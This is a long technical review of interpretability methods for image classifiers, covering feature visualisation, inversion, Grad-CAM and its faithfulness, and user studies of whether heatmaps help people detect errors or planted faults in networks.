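
Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step, so patterns that excite the unit only when aligned exactly with the grid don't survive. Mahendran and Vedaldi say that it compensates for the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers, and their picture for "tree frog" in AlexNet has larger and crisper shapes with jitter than without. It is reasonable to assume that a photograph shows the same thing after a small shift, but if the unit is sensitive to exact position, the picture won't reveal it.

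Fourier parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts their strengths instead of the pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi start with random wave coefficients. At each of 1,000 steps, they convert the coefficients to pixels, apply a random shift, scaling or rotation, and compute the gradient with respect to the coefficients. They say the wave description suppresses high-frequency noise, but it can't do this on its own. Waves can produce every image that pixels can, and plain gradient ascent with an unscaled Fourier transform takes the same steps as it would in pixels, apart from their overall size. The benefit comes from scaling the coefficients so that coarse waves change faster, as Olah and colleagues did in *Feature Visualization*. If the program divides each coefficient by its frequency before converting to pixels, then for equal gradients a wave of twice the frequency changes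 only a quarter as much at each step, so broad shapes form early and noise builds up slowly. This again assumes that natural images are mostly coarse structure.

All of these remedies work on small neighbourhoods, and none uses information about what a whole object looks like. Nguyen and colleagues show images for "bell pepper" that contain scattered pieces of pepper instead of one pepper. They offer two explanations, which would produce the same picture. The network may have learned only local clues, such as shiny green skin, or it may have learned the whole shape, but changing pixels one by one makes it easier to add another bit of skin than to assemble a pepper.

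Zhu and Cangelosi are more confident. They visualised class scores in three CNNs and a vision transformer, found red and black spots for "ladybug" in all four, and concluded that the class-score units capture the global structure of a class and not just its texture. But in their MobileNet pictures the same insect appears over and over, which fits a reliance on local features at least as well, as they acknowledge when comparing the networks.

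A unit may also respond to several different things. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face unit in CaffeNet that responds to both human and lion faces. Different random starting images tend to produce similar pictures, so repeating the procedure often fails to reveal the second kind of face. One remedy is to sort the training photographs into clusters and start from the average of each cluster. This gives more varied pictures, but the program then starts from a rough photograph.

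### Learned image generators

A more radical remedy is to stop changing pixels altogether. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network, a generator $G$, to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into an image that resembles an ImageNet photograph. The program then searches for the best code $h$:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big( a(G(h)) - R(h) \big).$$

The gradient runs from the chosen unit back through the image and the generator to the code. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, so the image stays coherent. The resulting images have natural colours and whole objects, which earlier ones mostly lacked.

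The assumption about natural images is now whatever the generator learned from its training photographs. It is much richer than "neighbouring pixels are similar", but harder to inspect. If a picture for "candle" shows a candle on a table, the table may come from the unit or from what the generator learned about candles. The pictures also had limited variety and resembled the nine real photographs that activated the unit most strongly. A later version increased the variety by adding random noise at each step and a learned model of plausible codes.

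Chen and colleagues objected to all strict constraints. They wrote that visualisations with clear meanings are biased towards people's preferences, and that showing all the information in a filter usually gives a chaotic result. The comparison between coloured static and generated candles largely supports this view. A constrained picture still excites the unit, so the constraint doesn't make it false, but its clarity comes partly from the designer's choices.

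### Inversion

Activation maximisation looks for an image that excites one unit. Inversion starts from all the activations that a photograph produces in some layer and looks for an image that reproduces them. If $\Phi(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, and $\Phi_0$ is the list for the original photograph, the program minimises

$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0 \rVert^2} + R(x) .$$

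The search starts from random noise, so everything in the resulting picture comes from the activations or the penalty. Deconvolution, by contrast, also uses the switches from the layers in between.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed 100 photographs from each of the 20 layers of AlexNet, counting ReLU and pooling steps as layers. The reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognisable but became fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in a different arrangement. For example, a photograph of a flamingo became a picture of several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. The last layers of the network produce nearly the same output for these pictures as for the original.

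They also inverted small groups of cells from the middle of each layer. In some cases, these cells depended on a much smaller area of the photograph than they could have drawn on. This gives some support to Grad-CAM's practice of placing each cell over a small square.

The penalty has a large influence here too. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose its strength partly by eye and made it a hundred times stronger for the last layers than for the first. At that strength, the average error in the last layer was 8.5% of the typical distance between the activations of two different photographs. The weakest setting reduced the error to 5.3%, but they report that with a much weaker penalty the images barely resembled natural images.

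"Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images" (2015) uses one program for both inversion and activation maximisation. For inversion, the program minimises the distance between the network's representations of a generated image and a given photograph. Replacing that distance with a term that rewards the activation of a single unit gives activation maximisation. If the term instead rewards every unit that was active for the photograph, in proportion to its activation, the result is a caricature that exaggerates the patterns the network detected there. Google's "inceptionism" images, better known as deep dreams, are made in a similar way.

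The "CNN visualization" beside Grad-CAM in Zhang and colleagues' comparison figure comes from Mahendran and Vedaldi. Zhang and colleagues describe it as estimating the image that maximises a unit's activation, but the program can also do other things, such as invert a photograph. This matters for the comparison because an inverted photograph contains whatever a layer has kept about the scene, including things that had no effect on the class. Unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, it stays the same whichever class the viewer asks about.

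A second network can also be trained to do the inversion faster. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes one that turns activations back into images in about 5 milliseconds each. It learns its assumptions about natural images from the training photographs, and its training reduces the error in the image instead of the error in the activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi warn that such a network may return an average of all the images that fit the activations. If a bird facing left and a bird facing right fit equally well, the output may be a blur of the two. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that there is no mathematical guarantee that the result reflects what the original network represents.

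### MACO, VITAL and sampling

Recent methods try to make the assumption about natural images more accurate without relying entirely on a generator. MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization), which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, again treats the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The magnitudes set the balance between coarse and fine detail, while the phases largely determine where edges and shapes appear. As Zhu and Cangelosi explain, MACO fixes the magnitudes at those of natural images and optimises only the phases.

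The program therefore can't produce static by strengthening the fine waves, but every picture has the same balance of coarse and fine detail, even if the unit would respond best to a flat colour or a very fine mesh. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) also applied MACO to concepts extracted from a network and built an interactive demonstration covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

VITAL, which Gorgun and colleagues published in 2025, compares features inside the network instead of waves. It adjusts the image so that the statistics of these features resemble those for real photographs, and gives priority to features relevant to the chosen unit. It assumes that an image is natural if the network's features respond to it as they do to photographs, so the choice of reference photographs affects the picture.

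Both methods still end with an optimised image, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, think this is a mistake. They point out that maximising $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ amounts to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

$$e^{a(x)} \, e^{-\lambda R(x)} .$$

The second factor acts as a model of natural images. For the L2 penalty, this model is an independent bell curve for each pixel. The most probable image under it is plain grey, yet nearly every image drawn from it looks like static. Their main objection to activation maximisation is that the most probable image can be quite unlike a typical one, so the method returns an extreme case that may not represent what usually excites the unit.

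They propose drawing samples instead. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images, they want images from

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly activation counts and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take three kinds of image that make up 90%, 9% and 1% of photographs and produce activations of 0, 1 and 5. With $\beta = 1$, the share of the third kind rises from 1% to 56%, but the others don't disappear. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Nguyen and colleagues had described an earlier sampling method along these lines, in which each step follows the gradient of the unit, follows the gradient of a model of natural images and adds a little noise.

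For $p(x)$, Zhou, Luo and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image, computes the unit's activation for it and nudges the image towards a higher activation. They tested it on a convolutional version of the image model DINOv3. As units, they used features that another network had extracted from one layer, rather than single filters, which often mix several concepts.

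For 100 randomly chosen features, four people and two AI models rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92 and MACO 1.92, at similar levels of activation. DiffExplainer, which steers an image generator through its text prompt, scored 1.95. The difference is sizeable, but the ratings measure whether viewers see a common theme, and there was no independent record of what the features respond to.

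Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a model of natural images may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Their method is also slower and needs more memory than optimisation. In another experiment, they added a second goal, matching a fixed text prompt, and increased its influence in four stages. The pictures changed substantially, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different images can therefore excite a feature about equally, and which one the viewer saw depended on the second goal.

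## What can a person learn about one decision from each picture?

The photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat in *Grad-CAM* is a good test of an explanation because it contains evidence for two classes. The explanation of the "tiger cat" score should differ from the explanation of the "boxer" score, and both should depend on what is in this photograph.

### One photograph, two classes

Selvaraju and colleagues call the guided backpropagation pictures for the two classes indistinguishable. A viewer learns from them which edges and textures activated the network, but not which class those features supported.

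In a photograph of a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM marks a different animal for each class. Selvaraju and colleagues also covered small patches of the photograph and recorded how the score changed, and this test picked out very similar areas. But they concede that the coarse heatmap doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. The stripes, the ears and the outline of the head all lie under the same bright area.

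A synthesised image for "tiger cat" shows what the network responds to in general for that class, and does not depend on the photograph being classified. It might contain stripes and pointed ears, which would suggest that the network has learned to associate them with the class. The viewer would still have to guess whether those features affected the decision about this particular cat.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged heatmap by the guided backpropagation image, pixel by pixel, and is meant to show fine detail that differs between classes. Suppose guided backpropagation gives 0.5 at one of the cat's stripes and 0.6 at the edge of the dog's ear, while the "tiger cat" heatmap is 0.9 at the stripe and 0.05 at the ear. The products are 0.45 and 0.03, so the stripe stays visible and the ear almost disappears. With the "boxer" heatmap, the reverse happens. Selvaraju and colleagues found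 that replacing guided backpropagation with deconvolution gave similar results but more artefacts.

Guided Grad-CAM, the product of a Grad-CAM heatmap and a guided backpropagation image, can't show which details within a region mattered to the decision. "Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" presents the stripes, pointed ears and eyes in one such picture as features that matter for "tiger cat". But the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which hardly changes with the class, and Grad-CAM supplies only the coarse region. A network that recognised the cat by the shape of its head could produce the same stripes, as long as guided backpropagation picked them up and the heatmap covered them. Guided Grad-CAM also fails tests in which researchers randomise the network's weights and check whether the picture changes.

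Even the separation of cat from dog is not guaranteed in newer systems. Vision-language models score how well an image matches a piece of text, and Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, report that heatmaps for these models often mark a dog when the text is "cat". The model represents each text as a list of numbers, and related words have similar lists. If $\theta$ is the angle between the lists for "cat" and "dog", and the heatmap depends linearly on the text, then

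$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + \text{a remainder specific to "cat"} .$$

$\cos\theta$ averaged 0.59 across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names and was never zero, so the cat's heatmap always includes some of the dog's. The researchers remove the shared part from the text before computing the heatmap, much as Finer-CAM subtracts a similar class. They report consistent improvements across three models and five heatmap methods, and also ran a user study.

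### Doctors, nurses and dumbbells

Both kinds of picture have helped people notice that a network had learned the wrong thing. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test set. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

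Selvaraju and colleagues added images of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same and retrained the network. The retrained network was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set. In their examples, its heatmaps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. Both the old and new networks correctly classified one photograph as "nurse", but the old network's heatmap highlighted the face and the new one's highlighted the sleeves. Someone who saw only those two classifications would have had no reason to prefer either network.

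The heatmaps showed only a location, which people then had to interpret. A bright patch on a face could also mean that the network had learned to detect glasses or surgical caps. Selvaraju and colleagues reached their conclusion about gender by combining the heatmaps with the pattern of errors and a count of the training images, and the errors alone might have been enough. Still, the heatmaps gave them a specific suspicion, which the retrained network's better accuracy supports.

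A heatmap can also raise doubts about a single answer. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering system built on AlexNet what a person in a photograph was hitting. It answered "tennis ball", but the heatmap did not mark the ball, and they concluded that the system had relied on context. This reading is reasonable, although a ball is small compared with a Grad-CAM cell.

The best-known success of synthesised images is *Inceptionism*, in which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google used activation maximisation with a constraint that gave the image similar statistics to natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Their images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

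A constraint of this kind is unlikely to have added the arms, though a learned generator might have, as with the table under the candle in the previous section. The images are therefore good evidence that arms raise the "dumbbell" score. They don't show how much an arm contributes in any given photograph, or whether the network would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe no follow-up like the retraining of the doctor and nurse network, so their account of the cause is a guess. But they could discover the link to arms without suspecting it beforehand or finding a photograph that revealed it, whereas with Grad-CAM someone has to choose which photographs to examine.

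### The first user studies

A few striking cases can't show how often these pictures help people, so Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one, they took photographs that each contained exactly two kinds of object, made a picture for one of the two classes, and asked 43 workers which object the picture depicted. The study covered 90 combinations of photograph and class, with nine answers for each picture.

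Workers chose the right class in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with deconvolution and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM was only about 11 points better than chance. The task also measures only whether people can tell which class a picture is for. A program that outlined the named object without running the network would have scored very well.

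In the other study, which was about trust, 54 workers saw a picture from AlexNet and one from VGG-16 for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. VGG-16 is the more accurate network, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 on this set of images. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

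Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the pictures can help people trust the network that generalises better. The result fits this, but people already showed most of the preference for that network with guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes one class from another. AlexNet's pictures may look worse. Zeiler and Fergus traced artefacts in their own pictures of AlexNet to the large steps its first-layer filters take. With only one pair of networks, the study can't show whether people were responding to the better network or to cleaner pictures. It also included no wrong predictions, so it couldn't test whether people would notice one.

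### Recognising a wrong prediction

Selvaraju and colleagues examined wrong predictions. VGG-16 labelled one photograph of a volcano "sandbar", and Guided Grad-CAM showed evidence for "sandbar" in the foreground and evidence for "volcano" in the right place. They wrote that seemingly unreasonable predictions had reasonable explanations. Such a picture helps a researcher who already knows that the answer is "volcano", but it could do harm when the viewer doesn't know, because it makes the mistake look reasonable.

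Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this with 950 people in 19 online studies, covering Grad-CAM and three other methods. Most of the photographs they used with Grad-CAM were of birds or everyday objects. They hid the names of the classes so that participants had to rely on the heatmaps. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its heatmap and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw heatmaps for four classes and had to pick the correct class, then the class they thought the network had predicted. The results for Grad-CAM on birds were:

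| | Network was right | Network was wrong | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a single prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | – |
| Picked the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 25% |
| Picked the network's prediction out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 25% |

The heatmaps did carry information about the network. Even when it was wrong, participants identified its prediction about twice as often as they would have by guessing. But they hardly did better than guessing at finding the correct class. This isn't surprising, because Grad-CAM describes the evidence for the network's scores, and a network that misidentifies a bird has no hidden record of the right answer. The top row of the table also gives little support for the more realistic hope that the heatmap would warn people of a mistake. Participants believed 67.2% of the wrong predictions, only about five percentage points below the figure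 for the right ones.

Participants did somewhat better with everyday objects, believing 70.8% of right predictions and 55.2% of wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the high level of belief to confirmation bias, but they had no comparison group without heatmaps, so some of it may come from a general tendency to trust a computer's answer. The participants were also not bird experts, who might read the same heatmaps differently.

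Participants still valued explanations, even though the explanations did little to help them catch errors. Across all the methods, they said that a network without explanations would need to be 6.2% more accurate before they would prefer it in low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones.

This makes trust ratings hard to interpret, but researchers still collect them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated plain-gradient maps on whether each gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the relevant parts of artworks, then ranked seven heatmaps, including Grad-CAM's, by how well they matched those parts. The ratings measure satisfaction and the rankings measure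 agreement with people, but neither would show whether participants could recognise a wrong classification, so these studies don't change the conclusion from *HIVE*. In their review, Eshghi and colleagues note that researchers often measure faithfulness, localisation and human trust with different protocols.

A large chest X-ray study from November 2026 is more informative, although no participants judged heatmaps in it. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a CNN and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested each on 303,768 decisions from that hospital, another American one and two in Hanoi. People who use heatmaps as a safeguard assume that a reader will notice when the bright region is in the wrong place. To quantify this, Chapagai and colleagues measured how concentrated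 the heatmap was within the chest area. A value of 1 means that it is no more concentrated there than elsewhere.

For the CNN's positive findings, the median of the heatmap measure was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the findings were right or wrong. On a score for separating right findings from wrong ones, where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect, the heatmap measure got 0.484 at the training hospital. The network's margin, the distance between its class score and the cut-off for reporting a finding, got 0.646. Adding the heatmap measure to a detector based on the network's confidence never raised the score by more than 0.011.

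In Hanoi, the CNN's heatmaps were more useful by themselves, with a score of 0.618, but still less useful than the margin, at 0.685. Adding the heatmaps to the detector made it worse, because more concentrated heatmaps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half of the Hanoi findings with the largest margins, the share of false findings fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it only to 50.3%.

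Chapagai and colleagues point out that their CNN ends in global average pooling, so its class activation map contains the same numbers as the class score, arranged by position. Such a map isn't independent evidence about whether the score is right, which is one reason not to expect much more from it. A radiologist might still notice things that a measure of concentration misses, such as a bright patch on the wrong part of a lung. But they also cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

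### Predicting what the network will do

People may learn more from heatmaps about a network's general behaviour than about whether a single prediction is right. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers to new images. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some participants saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, so a heatmap couldn't reveal the answer. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps unrelated to the network. The experiments covered six heatmap methods and used data from 1,150 people.

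The first network classified huskies and wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. On average, people predicted its answers correctly 61.6% of the time without heatmaps and 82.5% with Grad-CAM, the best result of the six methods. They scored 58.6% with the unrelated maps, so the benefit didn't come just from having something extra to look at.

The second network distinguished two families of leaves that people can't easily tell apart by shape. Grad-CAM raised accuracy from about 75% to 83%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three pixel-level methods produced significant gains, perhaps because veins and leaf edges are too fine for Grad-CAM's grid.

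The third experiment used a ResNet-50 that often confused red foxes with kit foxes. No method helped. People averaged 59.9% without heatmaps and 53.7% with Grad-CAM, and the differences between groups were not significant.

Colin and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing where the evidence is from what it is. For the huskies and wolves, the location was almost all people needed to know. Once they saw that the heatmaps fell on the background and not on the animal, they could predict the network's answers. Heatmaps for foxes of two species can be bright in the same places, so the viewer still has to work out which features there separate the species. Heatmaps were also less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike, which suggests this explanation is right, but with only three datasets the evidence is not conclusive. Low faithfulness did not explain the pattern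 well, because the methods that scored best on a standard faithfulness measure were often among the least useful to people.

In both the husky case and the doctor and nurse case, people looked at many heatmaps and found a pattern they could describe as a place in the image. This is much easier than deciding from one heatmap whether one prediction is right.

### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

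Even a pattern across many images may go unnoticed if people don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on false cues, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They told only one of the two groups about possible false cues.

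Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the pixel gradients over several noisy copies of an image. Others saw scores for named concepts, computed with a method called TCAV, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. Among uninformed participants, the median rating for a faulty network was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Among participants who knew that there might be a false cue, only those with TCAV gave a median rating of 2, while the median with SmoothGrad stayed at 3.

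Adebayo and colleagues used an automated measure to test guided backpropagation, one half of Guided Grad-CAM, though they did not test Grad-CAM itself in this study. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the children in the pre-puberty group, one of five age categories, so that a network could learn to recognise the group by the tag. They compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.81 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.61 for a network that didn't, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network used it. On X-rays without the tag, the two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.75 to each other, so someone with no tagged X-rays would see little sign that one network relied on the tag.

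*Explainer Divergence Scores*, also from 2022, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same problem and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective at detecting unknown false cues. Adebayo and colleagues did find that feature attributions can help someone confirm a visible cue they already suspect, provided they have images that contain the cue and compute the map for the class associated with it.

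Synthesised images should have an advantage when nobody has real images that trigger a fault. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 faults in a ResNet-50. One fault made the network answer "bullfrog" when a smiley emoji was pasted anywhere in a photograph. Another made it more likely to answer "cicada" when a photograph contained a fork. Other faults were triggered by a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans.

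They first tested 16 attribution methods, including Guided Grad-CAM, on photographs with a pasted patch and measured how closely each map matched the patch's position. Only occlusion, which hides parts of the image and records the change in the output, consistently did better than an edge detector that used no information about the network. The test favoured these methods, because an engineer looking for an unknown fault would not normally have photographs that contain whatever triggers it.

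Casper and colleagues tested the synthesised images on 1,000 people. Participants saw images that a method had generated for a faulty class and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Participants averaged no more than 50% correct with any of the nine methods. The best methods included two that search for patches able to fool the network, and a version of activation maximisation that uses a small network to generate the image. The version that uses the Fourier parameterisation was among the worst. Both versions maximise the same class score and differ mainly in how they represent the image, so whether anyone finds the fault can depend on the assumptions built into a synthesised picture.

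Pictures of internal units helped less than pictures of the class score. To choose the units, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each one in the second-to-last layer and visualised the ten that raised the faulty class's score the most. They suggest that the network detects a trigger through many units together, and that pictures of single units often contain distracting features. Other researchers have tested whether people can predict a filter's response from its picture, but correct predictions wouldn't show that the filter mattered to a class.

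Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods achieve more than attribution methods while needing less. But they tested attribution methods by comparing heatmaps with a patch's position, and synthesis methods by measuring people's answers. A person might recognise an emoji from a heatmap that matched its outline poorly, so the results don't establish which kind of picture is more useful to people. Planted faults also tend to be strong associations, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real faults may be much harder to find.

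## Does a Grad-CAM heatmap show what the network used?

People can learn about a network from a heatmap only if the heatmap accurately shows what the network used. Tests of this often confuse finding the object with finding the evidence the network used, which may be elsewhere in the image, like the water around a boat. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for images of tissue. It tests whether altering a highlighted region changes the prediction and, separately, whether the region makes sense to a pathologist, and an explanation can pass either test and fail the other.

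Researchers can test whether a heatmap locates an object by comparing it with an outline drawn around the object. Testing whether the heatmap shows what the network used is much harder, because nobody knows the correct regions to compare it with. Draelos and Carin point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that if people could outline the regions a network used, they would not need explanation methods.

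### Finding the object

In 2017, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with other methods on ImageNet, using the same kind of box test as for the ReLU. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM got the class or the box wrong for 56.51% of the photographs, compared with 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for an older method based on pixel gradients. With five guesses per photograph, CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM, getting 45.14% wrong compared with 46.41%.

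These figures also depend on the classifier, because an answer with the wrong class counts as an error even if the box is correct. CAM needed a rebuilt VGG-16, which misclassified 33.40% of the photographs, compared with 30.38% for the original. Among the photographs each network classified correctly, CAM's box was right about 64% of the time and Grad-CAM's about 62%. Grad-CAM's narrow win on single guesses therefore came from the better classifier rather than better heatmaps. This is still a practical advantage, since Grad-CAM works without rebuilding the network.

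The pointing game is a simpler test. The tester names a type of object in the photograph, and the method produces a heatmap for it. If the brightest point lies inside the outline of any object of that type, the tester counts a hit. The score is the fraction of heatmaps that are hits.

Selvaraju and colleagues modified the pointing game, which counts a hit when a heatmap peaks on the object. They made heatmaps for the network's five most likely classes, whether or not those objects were present, and let a method reject a class if the heatmap's maximum fell below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class also counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, and c-MWP, an earlier method that traces evidence backwards through the network using probabilities, scored 60.30%. Grad-CAM's score includes an unknown number of correct rejections, so it is not the share of heatmaps that peaked on the object.

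### Agreement with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the second claim against occlusion, a reference closer to what the network used. If a heatmap correctly marks the evidence, the patches that change the class score most when covered should also be the brightest.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared how heatmaps and occlusion ranked the patches of 2,510 images. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were the same, and 0 that they were unrelated. Grad-CAM averaged 0.254, compared with 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the network than all existing methods.

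Grad-CAM scored higher than those methods, but 0.254 is a weak correlation. One ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.254 squared). If the two measures are jointly normal, they would agree on which of two randomly chosen patches matters more to the score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Flaws in the occlusion test may explain some of the disagreement. A grey patch makes the image unlike anything in the training set, and covering one of a dog's eyes may change little if the other eye is enough for the network. So the low correlation doesn't prove the heatmaps wrong, although it doesn't support them either.

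### How averaging gradients can mislead

There is also a reason in the formula itself to expect errors. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, so every cell of the map gets the same weight. Take a network with a single feature map and these gradients:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} .$$

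The average gradient is 0.5, so the heatmap has a 2 in the top-left cell and a 0.5 in the bottom-right one. But the gradient in the top-left cell is −1, so raising its activation lowers the score. If the network ends in one fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, and the score, apart from a constant, is 4 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = −1. The top-left cell lowered the score by 4 and the bottom-right cell raised it by 3, yet Grad-CAM gives the top-left cell the highest value.

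Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM to solve this problem. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding the feature maps together:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij} .$$

In the example, this gives −4 and 3. After ReLU, only the bottom-right cell remains.

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM marks exactly the locations that raised the score, but only at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. This holds because the score in such a network is a constant plus a weighted sum of that layer's activations, and HiResCAM shows how much each cell contributes to the sum.

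HiResCAM's proof gives it an advantage over Grad-CAM only in networks with one fully connected layer and no global average pooling before it. ResNets and DenseNets end in global average pooling, so averaging the gradients loses no information, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to show what the network used. Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling to compare the two methods.

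Online workers compared 250 pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet variant without being told which method had produced which. For photographs of dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be bigger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM's heatmap to be more focused on the sofa in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. On the same network, Grad-CAM heatmaps also overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects than HiResCAM heatmaps did (31.8% against 29.1%).

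In this network, HiResCAM shows the calculation exactly and Grad-CAM doesn't, yet Grad-CAM matches the object better, so anyone choosing between them by overlap or by how sensible they looked would pick the wrong one. Grad-CAM's larger highlights don't always make the network look more sensible, though. In chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin found examples where Grad-CAM seemed to show that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) includes a malignant breast lesion that Grad-CAM marked more diffusely than other class-specific methods.

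### A network with a blind spot

Researchers can check a heatmap against a known answer by building a network that cannot use part of the image. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau removed the last pooling step from a version of VGG-16, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They then fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of these maps to the first fully connected layer, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the photograph, could not affect the output. The network still performed fairly well. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% without this restriction.

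They gave this network 100 composite photographs, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind part. They scored each heatmap by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values in the blind part and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole heatmap. A correct heatmap would be blank in the blind part and score 0%, while an evenly bright one would score about 49%. Grad-CAM scored 22.7%, Score-CAM 19.9%, Ablation-CAM 21.0% and Grad-CAM++ 28.8%. Results were very similar on a set of 100 generated images.

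The convolutional layers process the whole photograph, so a filter that responds to fur responds to both animals. The upper animal's fur raises the class score, so the filter's feature map gets a positive weight. Grad-CAM applies this weight to the entire map and therefore marks the lower animal's fur too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the part that the network can't use. The experiment with VGG-16 shows that the problem can also occur in a trained network.

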